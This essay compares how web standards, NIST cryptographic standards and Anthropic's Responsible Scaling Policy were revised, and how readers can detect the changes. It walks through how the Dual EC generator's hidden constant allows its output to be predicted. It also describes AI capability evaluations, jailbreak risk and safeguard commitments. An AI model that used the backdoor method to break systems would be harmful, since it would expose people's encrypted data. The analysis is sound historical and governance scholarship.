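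The Geolocation group itself gave up on the method. W3C reported that in 2022 the group had hoped to make the standard a "living standard" by regularly publishing updated Recommendations. Caceres later called that approach "operationally heavy and procedurally complex" for the changes the group planned. On 26 March 2026, two days after publishing the Recommendation, W3C (2026) moved Geolocation back to Candidate Recommendation, the previous stage, so that the groups could work faster. They plan to collect their changes and seek approval about once a year. Caceres said there would be "no purple boxes" in the meantime, meaning no marked amendments inside the text. The groups must still document substantive changes, but readers will no longer see each one beside the rule in force.

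### A standard with no final edition

People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the WHATWG in 2004 because they wanted to extend HTML in a direction W3C was not then pursuing. The group stopped giving HTML version numbers in 2011. Van Kesteren (2012), a longtime editor of web standards, complained that W3C made its editors produce "more stable" versions of their work while also maintaining the newest one, and called this a "time sink".

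A living standard has only one current text, which its editor updates whenever a change is ready. Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, only the editor and any deputies may modify it, taking into account the community's working rules, and every change is visible in a public repository. Each edit also produces a permanent snapshot of the whole standard at its own address. Even a minor edit to the HTML standard creates a separate copy of a document that would run to more than a thousand printed pages.

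The editor has considerable formal power, but the working rules restrict its use. Under the WHATWG checklist for changing HTML, at least two implementers, mostly browser makers, should be interested in a change and none should oppose it. Contributors also have to write tests and file reports with the teams behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari, so that each team knows what to change. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) gives the example of a proposed instruction for newer browsers to ignore a script meant for older ones. All the browser makers had indicated support, and the developers of WebKit, the software Safari is built on, had working code and were contributing tests before the editor accepted the change into the standard.

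These conditions keep the text close to what browsers do. They also give browser makers much more power than ordinary users to stop a change, since the checklist does not include user objections.

Continuous editing makes patent promises awkward, because a company's lawyers cannot approve a text that may change tomorrow. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes the arrangement adopted in 2017. Contributors promise free licences for any patents covering their own contributions, and broader commitments apply to periodic snapshots called review drafts. The WHATWG publishes a review draft of HTML about every six months, but browser makers still work from the living standard.

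For several years there were two HTML standards. W3C published HTML5 as a Recommendation in 2014, followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2, while the WHATWG kept editing its own text. The texts had a common origin but increasingly differed in details, so a web developer could follow one and violate the other. In May 2019 the two bodies signed an agreement to end this. W3C stopped writing its own versions of HTML and of DOM, the standard for how programs read and alter a web page. The WHATWG develops both as living standards, W3C's members raise their concerns there, and W3C can endorse a WHATWG review draft as a Recommendation. In January 2021 it did so for HTML, using the review draft of January 2020, although the living standard had kept changing in the intervening year.

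### What a reader can prove

| Question | W3C Recommendation | WHATWG living standard |
|---|---|---|
| What did the text say on a given day? | A dated copy of each published version, though two versions from one day can share an address | A permanent snapshot of each edit |
| Who changed it? | The responsible group, and usually the individual if the group drafts in a public repository | The contributor named in the repository |
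| Why? | Marked corrections, the group's decision and the discussion behind it | The message attached to the edit and the discussion behind it |

The WHATWG's record is more detailed. Its repository uses Git, which stores each edit with its author, its time and a short explanation. Git calculates an identifier for every edit from the files, those details and the previous edit's identifier. Altering an old entry would therefore change its identifier and all later ones, and anyone who had kept a copy could notice. The recorded time is weaker evidence because Git accepts whatever date a contributor's computer supplies. An outside copy, such as one in a web archive, would be better evidence of what the public could read on a disputed day.

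For W3C, the evidence is strongest at publication. Public notices give the time of each publication, and the Last Call identifies which requirements are about to change. Between publications, the working text may contain edits with no official standing, and Grant's correction was such an edit for more than a year. A reader who finds "null" in the working text would be wrong to assume that it is already the rule.

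Under both systems, the explanation of a change is only what the people involved chose to write down, so readers still have to compare the texts to find out whether it is fair.

Comparing versions of a living standard takes readers a lot of work. According to the WHATWG's working rules, a standard's changelog is its repository's history. Contributors label many edits as editorial, which helps, but nobody has to list which requirements the other edits made stricter or looser. To learn how a rule has changed over two years, a reader must search the history for edits to that passage, or compare two snapshots and find the relevant change among all the others. Browser engineers have a reason to do this for the parts they build, and many of the changes reach them through the checklist. Few other people have the time. OpenAI's repository for its Model Spec, which describes how its models should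 behave, gives outsiders the same kind of complete history, and they have to search or compare it in the same way.

W3C's process is slower partly because it pauses for public review. For two months, anyone interested in Geolocation could consider eight named changes. Under a living standard, they would have had to follow a stream of edits with no set time to object.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

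People who do read a change and object to it can still lose. W3C's most bitter dispute of this kind was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. Film companies and streaming services wanted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was then a W3C member, argued that it would put useful work at legal risk. In the United States, bypassing copy protection can be illegal even for a researcher looking for security flaws or a programmer making video accessible to disabled people. The EFF wanted W3C's members to promise not to use such laws against people doing legitimate work like this.

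W3C's members did not agree on a promise. In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's director, decided that EME should go ahead, and W3C published the objections with its responses. The EFF won enough support from other members to force a vote on the decision. Of the 185 members that voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

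The dispute was about adopting a new standard, not quietly weakening an old one, and W3C did not hide it. The objectors' demands, W3C's answers and the number of members on each side are still public. Critics could later use that record as evidence, but it did not give the 57 a veto or secure legal protection for the researchers.

The current rules still separate hearing an objection from accepting it. If Advisory Committee members dissent from a new Recommendation, W3C must publish the substance of their dissent and respond to it at least 14 days before publishing the Recommendation. A formal objection also holds up a specification until W3C resolves it, but a council drawn from W3C's staff and its two elected boards can overrule the objector. Members can still appeal to a vote, but since August 2025 appeals have been harder to win when turnout is low. PPC Land reports that when 5 to 15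 per cent of members' representatives vote, the votes for the appeal must be more than three times the votes against it.

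## US cryptographic standards: one weakness that passed review and one change that was reversed

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the cryptographic standards that federal agencies use to protect unclassified information. Companies around the world also build them into their products. NIST publishes drafts, invites comments and dates its versions, much as the Internet and web standards bodies do. Browser makers soon find out if a web standard does not work. A fault in a cryptographic standard is harder to notice, because a weak algorithm runs as smoothly as a strong one and may fail only against an attacker who knows the weakness.

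In 2006 NIST published a random number generator with a weakness, and kept the generator for years after experts publicly explained the danger. In 2013 it proposed lowering the security level of a new standard, but objectors persuaded it to drop the plan before the standard took effect.

### A generator with two unexplained constants

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. They usually start with a little physical randomness and stretch it with a published algorithm, which keeps a secret internal number called its state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the later output. Some of the output is public, because protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic, send some random numbers unencrypted and use others to make keys. The algorithm must therefore prevent anyone from working back from the output to the state.

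Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, was one of four generators in NIST's Special Publication 800-90 of June 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the two points to the number. In the 256-bit version, a generator whose state is the number s takes two steps:

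1. It multiplies Q by s, takes the x-coordinate of the result, drops 16 of the 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of that result as its next state.

The danger comes from the relation between the two points. There is some number d for which P = dQ. People who have only the points cannot find d, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and calculated one point from the other. Someone who knows d can predict the generator like this:

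1. Take 240 bits of public output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point sQ.
2. Multiply that point by d. Because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the x-coordinate of the result is the generator's next state.
3. Use the next piece of output to rule out the wrong guesses.

If d were 3, P would be three times Q, so sP would be three times sQ. A real d can have 78 digits, but the calculation is the same.

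Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Since they did not know d for the official points, they replaced Q with a point of their own. About half the guesses fail because the curve has no point with that x-coordinate, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* reported that 32 bytes of output identified the right one in every experiment. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, because they did not know how the designer had chosen Q. They suggested dropping more bits from each output or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

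### Warnings that NIST did not have to answer

Several people had seen the problem earlier. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct the history, partly from documents that NIST released under freedom of information law. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". An attacker needs that private key. Johnson added that Q could be generated another way, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked the idea and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designer to know the private key. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

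By January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had also found the attack, and the company applied for a patent on ways to exploit and prevent it. Ferguson reported it that year to a committee drafting a parallel standard for the American National Standards Institute. Few outsiders could follow the committee's work, and Kelsey later called its public review "not very public". According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own.

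NIST's final text seemed to allow this. An appendix explained how to generate new points, although it advised against doing so. But another paragraph required products that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the government's standard for cryptographic products, to use the points supplied. A company that protected its customers by choosing new points would therefore lose the certificate. The requirement was already in a 2004 draft, and NIST left it unchanged when it added the appendix. To see the problem, a reader had to connect the two passages and know about an attack that NIST did not mention in either.

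Critics who wrote to NIST about a different fault also failed to get it fixed. NIST took comments on the draft from 16 December 2005 to 1 February 2006. In March the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was noticeably biased. In May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko published a stronger attack and saw "no reasons to use this generator". Outputting far fewer bits at each step was the obvious way to stop these attacks, and it would also have closed the back door. NIST published the generator in June without reducing the bias. The objections had missed the deadline, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments, including some that Johnson sent on 31 March.

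In November 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought Shumow and Ferguson's attack to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised against using Dual EC at all. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. The critics could prove that the secret numbers existed but not that anyone had kept them. By asking for evidence of that, NIST avoided asking why a public standard needed constants of unknown origin, which it could have investigated.

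Dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, although many cryptographers then assumed that nobody used it, partly because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included this choice.

### A revision that repaired the back door

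One revision of the standard helped the attacker. Software using Dual EC could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state at each request. In the 2006 version, this often defeated the attack. The attacker could still calculate sP, but the generator mixed the extra data into s before multiplying by P, so its next state came from a different multiple of P.

In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request. The generator now calculated sP straight after sQ, before mixing anything in, so the attack worked again as long as the attacker could guess the extra data. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by researchers who studied the case, gives NIST's official reason as "backtracking resistance", meaning that an attacker who steals the current state cannot use it to recompute the latest output. The researchers point out that NIST could have achieved this more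 efficiently by reordering the existing steps. They suspect that the NSA asked for the change after noticing that the extra data had broken its back door, but they have no direct evidence and leave open whether anyone intended the effect.

NIST recorded the change in the new version and gave a reason that made it look like a small gain in security. Almost seven years later, in January 2014, Tanja Lange noticed that the step was a later addition. Two other researchers had already realised that the back door depended on the step, but they had not compared the versions and did not know that the original standard lacked it.

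### Withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Nobody has published the number d, so the evidence that the NSA kept it remains indirect.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover real data, and that nobody had done it. A team including Bernstein had posted such a demonstration the month before. They put their own points into four TLS libraries and attacked the connections with a 16-processor cluster. The attack took less than three seconds against one version of RSA's library and between one and about three hours against Microsoft's. OpenSSL was harder to attack in some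 cases because it mixed in extra data that the attacker had to guess.

NIST removed Dual EC from a draft revision in April 2014. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) noted that this was more than six months after the leaks. NIST took comments from November to the end of December on another draft, which listed the other changes in an appendix, and published the final version in 2015. Dual EC had stayed in the standard for more than seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

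### SHA-3 and its capacity

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which software uses for tasks such as signing documents. A good hash function resists two kinds of attack. In a preimage attack, an attacker who has a fingerprint looks for a message that produces it. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two messages with the same fingerprint, which is much easier. If the fingerprint has n bits, the best possible function resists preimage attacks up to about 2^n attempts and collision attacks up to about 2^(n/2).

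After researchers broke or weakened several older hash functions in 2004 and 2005, NIST held an open competition for a new one, SHA-3. According to NIST's *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 202, SHA-3 Standard* (2014), cryptographers submitted 64 entries, and the public had eighteen months to study the five finalists. In October 2012 NIST chose Keccak, designed by a European team. The competition rules required n bits of preimage resistance for an n-bit hash, and Keccak met this requirement as submitted.

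Keccak has an internal state of 1,600 bits. At each step it mixes a block of the message directly into one part of the state, but not into the rest, which is called the capacity. With a capacity of c bits, Keccak resists every attack up to about 2^(c/2) attempts, unless the fingerprint is short enough to make the attack easier on any function. For an n-bit fingerprint, its preimage resistance in bits is therefore the smaller of n and c/2, and its collision resistance is the smaller of n/2 and c/2. A larger capacity leaves less room for each message block, so hashing takes longer.

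In 2013 NIST proposed to halve the capacity of the 256-bit and 512-bit versions:

| | SHA3-256 as submitted | SHA3-256 as proposed | SHA3-512 as submitted | SHA3-512 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output length, n | 256 | 256 | 512 | 512 |
| Capacity, c | 512 | 256 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Preimage resistance | 256 | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| Collision resistance | 128 | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Message bits per step (1,600 − c) | 1,088 | 1,344 | 576 | 1,088 |

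The 256-bit version would have taken in about 24 per cent more of the message at each step, and the 512-bit version 89 per cent more. Collision resistance would have stayed the same, but preimage resistance, measured in bits, would have halved. For SHA3-256, the number of attempts needed for a preimage attack would have fallen from 2^256 to 2^128. Even so, a trillion computers each making a trillion attempts a second would need about eleven million years to make 2^128 attempts.

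Kelsey (2013), in *SHA3*, gave NIST's reasons for the change at a conference that August. The submission's preimage resistance made it much slower, and he found it hard to see why that tradeoff made sense. He also wanted each function to have one security level, 128 or 256 bits, against every kind of attack. Extra strength against preimages does not help a system that a collision would break, because an attacker who can choose will try for a collision. He acknowledged in his summary that this was "a pretty big change from the submission".

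### Objections and reversal

*crypto day 4* (2013), a blog post by someone who attended the talk, called the announcement a bombshell because the function NIST planned to standardise was no longer quite the one that had won. Critics on NIST's mailing list pointed out that SHA3-256 would no longer offer the 256-bit preimage resistance people expected from a replacement for SHA-256. Commenters on Schneier's blog said the change was unfair to the losing teams, who had designed their entries to meet the stricter requirement.

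Keccak's designers sided with NIST. In *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013), they explained that they had chosen the large capacities to avoid disqualification and considered them a waste of resources. They had recommended lower ones to NIST in February. They wrote that capacity had always been adjustable and that anyone could reproduce the proposed functions with the code from their entry.

Schneier, whose own entry had been a finalist, wrote in *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (1 October 2013) that NIST had to standardise Keccak as submitted or risk publishing an algorithm that nobody would trust. He also claimed that NIST had made internal changes to the algorithm, but withdrew that claim four days later. By then he thought NIST had acted in good faith and had balanced security and speed better, but he still feared that people would refuse to use the result. Another objector, in *my comment to NIST about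 reducing capacity in SHA-3* (2013), also saw no secret agenda, despite believing there had been one behind Dual EC.

By then the designers had proposed a compromise "to improve public acceptance", in which all four hash functions would have a capacity of 512 (Keccak team, *A concrete proposal*, 2013). This restored 256-bit preimage resistance to SHA3-256 but not 512-bit resistance to SHA3-512, a level the team considered meaningless. NIST went further and returned to the original capacities. In early November, Christian Heimes passed the news on to other Python developers in *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3* (2013), relieved that he would not have to remove SHA-3 from the next release.

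NIST kept the smaller capacities for two additional functions with adjustable output lengths but renamed them. In August, "SHAKE256" meant a function with a capacity of 256. The new plan, as Heimes listed it in *SHA-3 (Keccak) support may need to be removed before 3.4* (2013), called that function SHAKE128 and used the name SHAKE256 for a function with a capacity of 512. Anyone who compared only the names in the two plans would have thought that NIST had doubled the function's capacity. NIST opened the draft standard, FIPS 202, to 90 days of comment in May 2014, and the final version took effect on 5 August 2015 (NIST, 2015).

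### Why the outcomes differed

Critics of the SHA-3 proposal could compare it with the requirement NIST had published years earlier, which the winning entry had met. The reduction from 256 to 128 was easy for anyone to see. Dual EC had no safer earlier version. The same P and Q were in a draft that the United States sent to the International Organization for Standardization in 2003, so a redline of any later version would have shown no change to them. Finding the weakness took mathematics, and the experts who found it could not make NIST respond before publication.

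The comparison explains only part of the dispute, because the SHA-3 proposal had been public for months before the main protest. NIST's slides at an IETF meeting in March 2013 already listed smaller capacities among the options. On 30 September, Kelsey (2013) told critics in *Sha3* that NIST had been presenting its plans for six months. The protest grew after the reports about the NSA, and Schneier wrote that the change would normally not have been "a big deal". The published requirement made the reduction easy to detect, but the loss of trust over Dual EC made it harder for NIST to go ahead.

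How strongly people objected also had little to do with the danger. NIST kept the weak generator for years but dropped a change that the designers, and eventually its best-known critic, considered technically sound. As a result, SHA3-512 takes in little more than half as much of a message at each step as it would have under the proposal.

### NIST's rules since 2016

NIST began reviewing its own procedures while both matters were still open. It published a draft of new rules in February 2014 and, as Dark Reading reported, asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to look at its cryptographic work. An independent panel of experts reported that July, and NIST used the panel's report and the public comments to prepare a second draft (NIST, 2016). It published the final version, NISTIR 7977, in March 2016. NIST still provides both drafts and the comments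 on them in its record of the document.

Several of the rules address what went wrong with Dual EC:

| Dual EC | NISTIR 7977 |
|---|---|
| NIST did not explain where P and Q came from | Specifications of new algorithms must describe the origin of any constants |
| NIST did not name the NSA as the designer | NIST will name an agency whose staff designed an algorithm, even if it cannot name the people |
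| NIST standardised the generator despite the objections about bias | NIST will publish and answer every comment it receives on a draft after asking for comments |

The first rule, the duty to answer comments, would have forced someone to answer Kelsey's 2004 question in public. But it covers only comments on drafts, and Shumow and Ferguson spoke a year after NIST had published the standard. For problems found later, NIST (2016) promises to work with cryptographers and to review its standards regularly, at least every five years for the most formal ones. An answer also does not have to satisfy the critic. The final decision "rests with NIST", and the document provides no appeal like the one available to an engineer who loses an argument after an IETF Last Call.

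The minimum comment period is 90 days for a new standard of the most formal kind but 30 for a Special Publication, the type of document that contained Dual EC. NIST had allowed 47 days for comments on the Dual EC draft. The NSA also remains closely involved. The law requires NIST to consult it, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. NIST says it makes its own decisions and will publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard.

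NIST must also give public reasons for all substantive changes to its drafts, but the new rule does not require it to disclose what else a change does. NIST had already given a reason for the March 2007 revision of Dual EC, but readers also needed to know what else the revision's extra step did.

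## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Its board approves each revision, and no outside body has to agree. Early versions obliged the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026 the policy has mostly obliged it to explain its decisions in public. Anthropic announced and explained that shift, but it did not mention the loss of several smaller commitments, which readers can find only by comparing the versions.

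### Nine versions

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Entry in the policy's changelog | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Eleven headed items | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two headed items | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | One item, with reasons | Yes |
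| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Two sentences and a link to the announcement | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Three points, plus "minor edits for style or clarity" | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | One sentence covering three points | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | One sentence covering three points | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Five numbered changes, with explanations | Yes |

The largest revision therefore has the shortest entry and no redline. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to use, as it would have been for the reorganised HTTP standards, but a list of the removed commitments would have helped.

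Anthropic usually describes a revision in two places, the changelog at the end of the policy and a note on the web page where it keeps the old versions (Anthropic, 2026), but the two descriptions do not always match. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment about AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the numbered sets of safeguards on which the policy was then based. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the changelog, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this promise. On the web page, it mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. For version 3.1, Anthropic describes two main updates on the web page and says that neither significantly changes the substance. In the changelog, it adds a third, on how it uses internal feedback, and acknowledges that one of the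 other two involves "some substantive changes".

### Who can change the policy

Under version 1.0, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. Version 2.0 added that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would propose the changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this arrangement, in which the Trust has a right to be consulted but cannot veto changes.

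Anthropic's promise to give advance notice of policy changes has weakened, though no changelog entry records this. In version 1.0, the company promised to record an update in the document before carrying it out, and in version 2.0 it promised to publish the new text before any change took effect. Version 3.4 requires publication only "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can release the company from a duty on the day readers first see it.

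None of the versions provides for a public comment period. Version 3.0 was already in force when readers found unclear passages in it, and Anthropic amended them five weeks later in version 3.1. The procedure requires a changelog that records "the differences from the prior draft", but Anthropic introduced its list for version 2.0 as "the most notable changes", which implies that the list is incomplete.

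### The pause in versions 1.0 and 2.0

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so it could support a pause.

Version 2.0 added another step before the pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to set up. If those were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

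According to the changelog, the update kept Anthropic's "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That fairly describes the aim, but none of the changelog's eleven items mentions interim measures or the promise about finances, so a reader would have concluded that the commitment to pause had not changed. Interim measures that really give the same assurance do not reduce safety, but Anthropic's own executives decide whether the measures meet that standard.

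The changelog also reports the removal of a commitment under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", so someone who read only the headings would have missed it. Anthropic had committed to protecting ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic said it removed the commitment because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need the protection.

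### A late evaluation and a longer interval

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. It had to test sooner if a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold threshold but extended the interval to six months.

In the changelog, Anthropic gives both figures and says it made the change because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It does not mention there that it had just missed the deadline, but in a note of the same date on the web page, it reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. The note added that the new policy extended the interval, by about three months, "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

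The note lists three other lapses. Anthropic had replaced some tests it had named in the policy without amending the policy. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed factor of six because Anthropic no longer thought anyone could measure such a buffer with confidence.

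Few companies volunteer this kind of information, and the public record shows what changed, in which direction, and what event prompted it. It also shows that Anthropic failed to follow some of its own rules and then relaxed them. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. Both conclusions may be right, but Anthropic itself decided how long the next deadline should be after missing the previous one.

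### Insiders and the release of Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 Security Standard specified which kinds of thieves Anthropic had to protect its model weights from. Until May 2025, the only group the policy explicitly excluded from this requirement was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against a skilled employee acting alone, or a less skilled one working for a government.

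Anthropic fully disclosed this change. The changelog quotes the old wording and explains the new, and readers could check both against a redline, the first Anthropic had published. According to the changelog, the main biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that makes the released model answer forbidden questions, than through theft, since few employees could steal the weights.

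Neither account mentions that version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Anthropic may have lowered the security standard because it was about to fall short of it, or its engineers may have discovered what was practical only when they tried to meet it. The published texts fit either explanation. Anyone who had relied on version 2.1 had about a week before the release to notice that the promise had become narrower, and Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

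### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

The next threshold in the policy concerned models' ability to do AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and by the time slower laboratory trials ended, the company had newer models. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

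Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Outsiders would have found that change much harder to detect, since the sentence about pausing could have stayed while the safeguards it depended on became trivial.

Version 3.0 divides the old commitments between two columns of a table. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, including making a strong argument at each threshold that the models will not cause a catastrophe. Most of the demanding safeguards are in this second column. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations but says in the introduction that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

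The accounts did identify this change, though not in plain terms. The announcement describes "more realistic unilateral commitments" and does not contain the word "pause". The policy's introduction is clearer. It acknowledges that the previous policy required Anthropic to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but a reader had to infer that Anthropic no longer had to stop when it fell short. Karnofsky made the most direct statement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but he published the post as his own view, not the company's.

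### The clause about rivals

Karnofsky also said that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes version 2.0 well, but the clause in version 1.0 was much narrower.

| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards | What it then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
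| 2.0 | When another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangered the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.4 | Whenever neither of two conditions about competitors holds | Explain in a public report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |

The changelog for version 2.0 does not list the first widening, from a rogue state to any careless competitor. This silent change was important because a company is far more likely to have a careless competitor than to face a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe.

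Version 3.0 made the exception the general rule. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It must then match or exceed their overall standard.

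If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready and it could not tell how close its competitors were, version 2.0 would have required it to hold back, because it could not show that a reckless competitor had already created the danger. It may go ahead under version 3.4, because it lacks the clear evidence of a lead that would oblige it to wait. Anthropic expects this kind of doubt to be common, saying that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether a situation applies.

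The stated argument for the reversal is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. But the introduction adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". If it did arise, the clause in version 2.0 would have allowed Anthropic to respond, provided it publicly acknowledged the danger. The clause did not cover the case in which Anthropic reached a threshold first and found that it could not build the safeguards alone.

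### Commitments that left without mention

Version 2.0 included a list of capabilities under investigation, which might need stronger safeguards but for which Anthropic had not yet set a threshold. The list had one entry, cyber operations, such as finding unknown software flaws and breaking into networks. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models for these capabilities and report notable results. Version 3.0 has no such list, and its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

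Two other commitments disappeared. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and it had tied its evaluations to growth in effective compute. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but it sets no numerical trigger.

Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions any of these losses. The introduction describes the new governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP", which gives readers no reason to look for missing commitments. Some of the missing material may have moved to the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on Anthropic's legal duties.

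Anthropic remained concerned about cyberattacks after its policy lost the cyber entry. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had had its powerful Mythos-class models since February but had not made them generally available until June, once it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend against such attacks. Anthropic therefore held back the models for four months over a danger for which its policy set no threshold. This was more than the policy required, but if Anthropic had done less, critics could not have pointed to a cyber threshold that it had ignored.

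### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Much of version 3.0 replaces duties to act with duties to publish. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

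The policy sets no level of risk above which Anthropic must not proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', and the board and the Trust must also approve it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk.

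Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable researcher could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic has to ask them for public comments within 30 days, but it can act before receiving them.

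Outsiders can check these duties more easily than the old ones, because anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, but few people could judge whether a security standard was in place. However, a company can publish every report on time and still build a dangerous model.

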